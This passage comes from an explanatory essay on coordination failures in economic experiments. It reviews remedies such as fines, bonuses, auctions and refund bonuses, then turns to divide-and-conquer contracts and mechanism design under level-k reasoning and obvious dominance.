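| Fines | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Disapproval only | 5.0 | 2.6 |

In groups that started again with neither option, effort rose briefly and then fell back to about 2. Fines helped roughly a third of groups reach the best equilibrium or come close to it, and greatly improved results in another third, although people didn't use them much. But four of the six groups that had sunk to the worst equilibrium before fines became available returned to it.

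Disapproval also let people point out low effort, so drawing attention to the problem wasn't enough to solve it. Fines made low effort more expensive, which gave people a more lasting reason to expect others to avoid it. Disapproval may work better before a group has failed. Le Lec and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Dugar in which groups could express disapproval from the start, and it improved coordination.

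### Bonuses and competition

A bonus for raising the group's lowest effort makes people willing to risk high effort with less confidence in one another. In the game that Dong and colleagues used, each unit of the lowest effort paid 6 points. If a bonus raised this to 10, a member would need to be only 79 percent confident in each of the three others, instead of 94 percent.

Brandts and Cooper (2006) introduced that game in *A Change Would Do You Good* and tried bonuses on groups that had typically already settled on an inefficient outcome. The bonuses improved coordination, and cutting them later had little effect on groups that had reached higher effort. After a cut, the game is as demanding as it was at first, but people have now seen each other choose high effort, which seems to be what the groups had lacked.

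Large bonuses worked no better than small ones. If people had compared a fixed belief about the others with the confidence they needed to try again, a larger bonus should have persuaded more of them. Perhaps an increase of any size makes people expect the others to try again.

Competition between groups can also help. Riedl and colleagues mention a 2002 experiment by Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel in which competing groups were more likely to reach better equilibria. Competition changes the rewards, but it may also make people expect more from their own group. Such expectations seem to matter even without a rival. Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2019), in *The Surprising Capacity of the Company You Keep*, found that more cohesive groups did better in weakest-link games, mainly because of their members' beliefs rather than greater concern for each other's earnings.

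### Paying for the right to play

An auction can improve coordination without changing what players gain or lose by choosing one effort over another. In 1993, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had people bid each round for places in the nine-person game described earlier, where pay depends on the median effort. If everyone chose the same effort, each player earned:

| Effort | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
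|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in dollars | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

If a place costs $1.25, only a median of 7 can produce a profit. Ann can see that the other eight players also paid $1.25 and infer that they expect a median of 7 and plan to choose 7, so she should choose 7 too. Game theorists call this forward induction, because players predict others' next moves from their past ones.

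Like Cachon and Camerer's compulsory fees, the price affects Ann's best choice only by changing her beliefs. In the experiment, people bid the price so high that they could recover it only in the best equilibrium, and then reached that equilibrium. Groups that played without auctions settled on worse equilibria.

People may not need the full chain of inference for this to work. Crawford and Broseta (1998), in *What Price Coordination?*, explain the results by combining strategic uncertainty with learning from earlier rounds. An auction also tends to give places to the most optimistic bidders, who are more likely to choose high effort anyway. But this selection can't fully explain why paying helps, because the compulsory fees worked too.

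Players may gain little from better coordination. Someone who pays $1.25 for a place in the game and earns $1.30 keeps only 5 cents, while a player in a free game where everyone chose 4 would keep a dollar.

*Bidding with money or action plans?* (Sherstyuk, Karmanskaya and Teslia, 2016) compares auctions with a scheme in which people bid for places by proposing an effort level, and the highest proposals win. If the winners must do what they proposed, no strategic uncertainty remains and the only equilibrium is the efficient one.

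### Comparing the remedies

A dash in the table means that the results described here don't cover play after the remedy ended.

| Remedy | Main cost | Did the effect last? | Implication for the cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way messages | Very little | – | People doubted each other's plans |
| Leader | Losses for those who follow when others don't | Partly: nine successful groups fell to five | A few people who ignore the leader make high effort too risky |
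| Exchanged advice | A few clicks a round | – | People needed assurance from their partner as well as the right answer |
| Gradual growth | Time spent at a smaller size | In some groups, after growth had finished | Newcomers and existing members need a shared history |
| Choice of partners | Income lost by excluding people | – | Low effort was too safe for those who chose it, and complexity wasn't the obstacle |
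| Fines | Half the amount of each fine | – | Pointing out low effort isn't enough |
| Temporary bonus | Extra pay | Mostly | People needed to see each other choose high effort |
| Competition between groups | Depends on the rewards | – | Either incentives or beliefs could explain the effect |
| Auction | Most of the players' gains | – | Beliefs can change the outcome even when the gains from each choice stay the same |

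## Contracts for a joint project that depend on how far people reason

A bonus can raise effort in a group that has settled on low effort. With the right payments, an organiser can also ensure that everyone choosing low effort is no longer an equilibrium. But the cheapest such payments work only if people reason through several steps about what the others will do.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol can each invest 1 in a joint project.

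| Number who join | Each investor gets back | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | +0.5 |

All three joining is an equilibrium, and so is all three staying out, because anyone who joined alone would lose 0.4. If Carol thinks each of the others will independently join with probability p, she expects to get back 0.6 + 0.6p + 0.3p² from joining. That is more than the 1 she puts in only if p is above about 53 percent.

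### Divide and conquer

Now suppose the organiser publicly promises a payment of 0.41 to Ann and 0.11 to Bob if they join, and nothing to Carol.

1. Ann gets at least 1.01 by joining, even if nobody else does, so she joins.
2. Bob can work out that Ann will join. He then gets at least 0.9 + 0.11 = 1.01, so he joins whatever Carol does.
3. Carol can work out that Bob has worked this out. With both of the others in, she gets 1.5, so she joins too.

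Everyone joining is now the only equilibrium, and it costs the organiser 0.52. If the organiser paid all three the same amount, each would have to get more than 0.4, for a total of more than 1.2, because otherwise everyone staying out would still be an equilibrium.

Economists call this approach "divide and conquer". In *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, Segal (2003) studied what happens when an organiser can't rely on people to coordinate on the equilibrium the organiser prefers, or must offer everyone the same contract. The effects of these restrictions depend on whether people become more or less eager to take part when others do. The three investors become more eager, which is why their game has a bad equilibrium.

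*Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter 2024) presents a related result, first published in 2004, about workers whose effort the employer can't see. The employer can pay them only if the project succeeds. Suppose working costs each of three people 1, the project is certain to succeed if all of them work, and each person who shirks halves the chance of success. Someone who expects both of the others to shirk needs a bonus of 8, because working raises the chance only from 12.5 to 25 percent. The bonus needed falls to 4 for someone who expects one other person to work, and to 2 for someone who expects both to work.

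Bonuses just above 8, 4 and 2 therefore make working the only equilibrium, at a total cost of about 14. Equal bonuses would have to be about 8 each, or 24 in total. If the employer could trust the workers to coordinate, bonuses of 2 each would be enough. The workers are identical, so the unequal pay doesn't reflect merit. It saves money because each extra worker raises the chance of success by more than the last one did.

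*Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) finds a similar trade-off in teams whose members monitor one another. A contract that relies on the members to coordinate costs less, but then it is also an equilibrium for everyone to shirk.

How much an organiser should pay depends on how pessimistic they are about which equilibrium people will reach. In the investment game, the potential (a score that changes by the same amount as the payoff of whoever switches) is 0 when nobody joins, −0.4 when one person joins, −0.5 when two do and 0 when all three do. If the organiser could expect the investors to reach the outcome with the highest potential, a tiny payment would break the tie in favour of everyone joining. Chan proves in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* that, for a large class of such problems, a step-by-step scheme is best for any organiser more pessimistic than this.

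To reason this way, Carol must also know what the organiser has promised Ann and Bob. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, show that divide-and-conquer offers can arise when everyone can see them, but not when offers are private and people who receive an unexpected offer don't change their beliefs about what others were offered.

### If the third investor stops early

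Suppose Carol doesn't think about the payments to the others and gives each of them a 1/2 chance of joining. She expects to get back 0.975, so she stays out. Ann and Bob still come out ahead because of their payments, but the project fails, turning their combined stake of 2 into 1.8, and the organiser has spent 0.52 on it.

In the level-k model, the number of steps Carol needs depends on what she thinks unthinking investors do. If unthinking investors toss a coin, Ann and Bob join at level 1, so Carol joins at level 2. If they stay out, Bob joins at level 2 and Carol at level 3. In a game designed to reveal people's levels, Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2017) found that roughly 30 percent of people were at level 1 or below, a share that would be enough to make the cheapest contract unreliable.

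One remedy is to pay Carol as well:

| Payments to Ann, Bob and Carol | Total | When Carol joins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41, 0.11, 0 | 0.52 | If she is confident that both of the others will join |
| 0.41, 0.11, 0.03 | 0.55 | Also if she gives each of them a 1/2 chance |
| 0.41, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.63 | If she is confident that Ann will join |
| 0.41, 0.41, 0.41 | 1.23 | Whatever she believes |

The extra 0.03 is cheap, but it is tailored to one particular belief about whether the others will join. If Carol gave each of them only a 40 percent chance of joining, she would expect 0.888 from the project and would still stay out. Paying her 0.11 is safer, because she then needs only one step of reasoning about Ann, who gains by joining whatever happens.

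Another remedy is to have the investors commit publicly, one at a time. The organiser approaches Bob only after Ann has joined, and Carol only after both have. With the original payments, Bob knows he will get at least 1.01, and Carol knows she will get 1.5. The total cost is still 0.52, but nobody has to predict anyone else's choice. In the leadership experiments described earlier, by contrast, followers could see the leader's choice but still had to guess what the other followers would do.

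Investing in turn could work even without payments. Carol would join if the others already had, Bob could foresee this, and Ann could foresee both of their choices. But Ann would have to do the most reasoning, and she would lose 0.4 if neither of the others followed.

### Refunds and failure bonuses

If the organiser can cancel the project, a much cheaper solution is an assurance contract, under which people pay only if enough others agree to pay too. If the three investors get their money back unless all of them join, none of them can lose by joining. But everyone staying out is still an equilibrium, because one person joining alone would change nothing.

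Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, uses the example of a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. The mayor will build it only if everyone agrees to help, in which case each person gains 900. Suppose walking to the town hall to sign up takes time and effort worth 10 to each person. The walk is worthwhile only if the chance that everyone else signs is above about 1.1 percent. In a town of 100 people who decide independently, even that chance requires each of the others to be about 96 percent likely to sign.

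Tabarrok proposes paying a bonus to people who signed up if the project fails. If everyone's agreement is necessary and the bonus is larger than the cost of signing up, signing up is best whatever the others do. In the investment game, a bonus of 0.01 is enough. An investor who joins gets 1.5 if the project goes ahead and 1.01 if it doesn't, compared with 1 for staying out. If everyone joins, the organiser doesn't have to pay the bonus.

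Refunds don't help when people have already used up what they put in, as Winter's workers have. And because the contract requires everyone to agree, a single mistake would leave the organiser paying the bonuses.

The organiser could require fewer signatures, but people who don't pay for a dike still benefit from it. Each person would then prefer that others pay, and the group would have to coordinate on who does. The problem is harder still if the organiser doesn't know how much each person values the project. In one of Tabarrok's examples, valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an organiser who maximises profit requires about half of the people to sign. The project then goes ahead only about half the time, even if it costs nothing to build.

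Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested failure bonuses with students at Purdue University. Groups of ten had two minutes to raise 300 for a project and could see each pledge as it came in. Each project was worth between 20 and 100 to each member, who knew only their own value. The values always added up to well over 300. Everyone got a refund if the group missed the target, and in some conditions they also got a bonus of 20 percent of what they had pledged. The last column of the table shows how often a campaign reached a point where one person could gain by paying the whole remaining amount.

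| Bonus if the campaign failed | Projects funded | One person could gain by finishing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 65% |
| On all pledges | 60.5% | 94% |
| On pledges in the first minute | 67.0% | 89% |

Bonuses helped many campaigns that would otherwise have stalled early. But once one person could profitably pledge the remaining amount, people still had a reason to wait for someone else to do it. Assuming every funded project passed through this stage, about two-thirds of the campaigns that reached it succeeded, whether there was no bonus or a bonus on all pledges. The bonus therefore seems to have made the inefficient equilibrium less likely without solving the problem of who should pay. The early bonus did slightly better, but the difference in funding rates between the two kinds of bonus was not statistically significant.

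With these bonuses, whether pledging was the best choice still depended on what others did, so the experiment doesn't directly test Tabarrok's original contract. Tabarrok cited laboratory experiments when he summarised the evidence for failure bonuses in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026).

### Designing for more than one level of reasoning

Mechanism designers usually assume that people will play an equilibrium. Crawford argues in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* that this assumption is weak for new mechanisms, which may have to work the first time, before anyone has learned to play them. A designer could assume level-k reasoning instead, but the results may depend heavily on people's levels.

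*Level-k Mechanism Design* (De Clippel, Saran and Serrano, 2016) discusses an example of Crawford's in which a buyer and a seller simultaneously name prices. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. The buyer's value and the seller's cost can be anywhere between 0 and 1. A level-1 buyer, who expects the seller to name a random price, bids two-thirds of the value. A level-1 seller asks for one-third plus two-thirds of the cost. The table shows what happens if the item is worth 0.8 to the buyer and costs the seller 0.4.

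| | Level-1 seller asks 0.60 | Level-2 seller asks 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 buyer bids 0.53 | No trade | Trade at 0.51 |
| Level-2 buyer bids 0.64 | Trade at 0.62 | Trade at 0.57 |

De Clippel and his co-authors asked which outcomes a designer can guarantee for any mix of people at level 1 or higher. They consider plans that specify one outcome for each combination of people's private information, such as the buyer's value and the seller's cost. They prove that a designer can guarantee a plan only if reporting this information truthfully is best for each person when everyone else does the same. Designers who assume equilibrium face almost the same restriction.

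To prove this, suppose a mechanism produces the planned outcome whatever people's levels are. Ann, at level 2, chooses the best reply to level-1 players and gets the outcome planned for her true information. She could have acted as if she had different information and got the outcome planned for that information instead. Since her choice was a best reply, she can't gain by pretending.

So limited reasoning doesn't let a designer achieve much more, at least for plans of this kind. The exceptions require everyone to be at the same level, or let the outcome vary with people's levels. De Clippel and colleagues describe an "exotic auction", designed by Crawford and others, that can raise unlimited revenue if both bidders' levels are odd but otherwise raises nothing. The main objection to designs based on one model of reasoning is that they can fail badly if the model is slightly wrong, and this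 auction is an extreme example.

*Mechanism design with level-k types* reaches a more optimistic conclusion about trade. If people use level-k reasoning, a designer can always get a buyer and seller to trade when both could gain, even without knowing what they believe about each other's levels. The results may differ because "trade whenever both could gain" does not specify the price, whereas de Clippel and colleagues' theorem covers plans that specify the whole outcome. De Clippel and colleagues also give an example in which their restriction disappears if the designer accepts more than one outcome.

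What a designer can achieve also depends on how level-0 players behave. In one of de Clippel and colleagues' mechanisms, each person sends a report and a number between −1 and 1. The designer uses the report only if the number is on a short list, and otherwise replaces it with a random but realistic report. A level-1 player who thinks others choose their numbers at random expects the designer to replace the others' reports. If people's private information is unrelated, these replacements are as good for the player as truthful reports. The player therefore does best by reporting truthfully with a number from the list, and higher-level players do the same. But the argument can fail if people expect others to be drawn to a number on the list, such as zero. De Clippel and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for experiments on how level-0 behaviour varies between mechanisms.

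Level-k designs can, however, tolerate small errors in the designer's model that would cause serious problems for designs based on equilibrium, as the same researchers show in *Continuous Level-k Mechanism Design* (2021).

### Making the best choice obvious

Another reply to the fragility objection is to use rules simple enough that the designer doesn't need to know how people reason. If one action is strictly best whatever the others do, everyone at level 1 or above will choose it, however level-0 players behave. But people don't always recognise that an action is strictly best.

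*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) proposes a stricter standard, that a strategy be obviously dominant. A strategy meets this standard if, wherever it first departs from an alternative, its worst possible result is at least as good as the alternative's best. Li proves that these are exactly the strategies people can recognise as best without comparing the options separately for each thing others might do.

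Suppose Bob values a prize at $10. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, he can't do better than bid $10. But this isn't obvious, because a bid of $11 might win the prize for $7, while a bid of $10 might win nothing. To see that $10 is best, he has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid. In a clock auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. Bob should stay in while the price is below $10 and then leave, since he can't lose money by staying in until then and would gain nothing by leaving earlier.

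Li tested this with 144 people at Ohio State University. The final price was within $2 of the theoretical prediction 31 percentage points more often in the clock auction than in the sealed-bid auction. Li also had groups of four divide cash prizes, either by taking turns choosing or by submitting ranked lists at the same time. Their choices led to the wrong allocation in 7 percent of games when they took turns and 36 percent when they submitted lists. When new groups played only once for much larger prizes, the figures were 8 and 40 percent.

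It is less clear why the clock auction works better. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) suggests that bidders consider only their immediate choice, whether to stay in or leave. In earlier experiments, changing what people earned from other bids strongly affected behaviour in sealed-bid auctions but had little effect in clock auctions. However, a replication of Li's auctions attributed nearly all of the difference to the feedback bidders received, not to the rising price itself.

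Li's experiment tested auctions and prize allocation, not coordination games. The best action in each game was the same whatever the others did, so the results don't show whether obvious rules help people who doubt one another. An experiment could test this by offering the same payments to investors who choose at the same time and to investors who commit in turn.

Joining is obviously dominant, by Li's definition, in three versions of the investment game: when each investor gets an extra 0.41, when there is a failure bonus, and when the organiser keeps the original payments but approaches the investors one at a time. The organiser doesn't need to estimate anyone's level of reasoning in any of these versions.

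But simple rules can be expensive, and they aren't always available. Paying each of Winter's workers just over 8 makes working the best choice whatever the others do, but this isn't obvious. Someone who works while the others shirk comes out only about 1 ahead on average, less than the roughly 4 they would gain by shirking while the others work. So the workers still have to compare the options case by case, even though the employer is paying them 24 in total instead of 14.

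Obvious dominance also doesn't measure how hard it is to work out what an option is worth. As Li points out, a multiple-choice mathematics test has an obviously dominant strategy, giving the right answers. If investors can't tell whether a project is likely to pay 1.5 or 0.5, simpler rules for joining won't help them find out.
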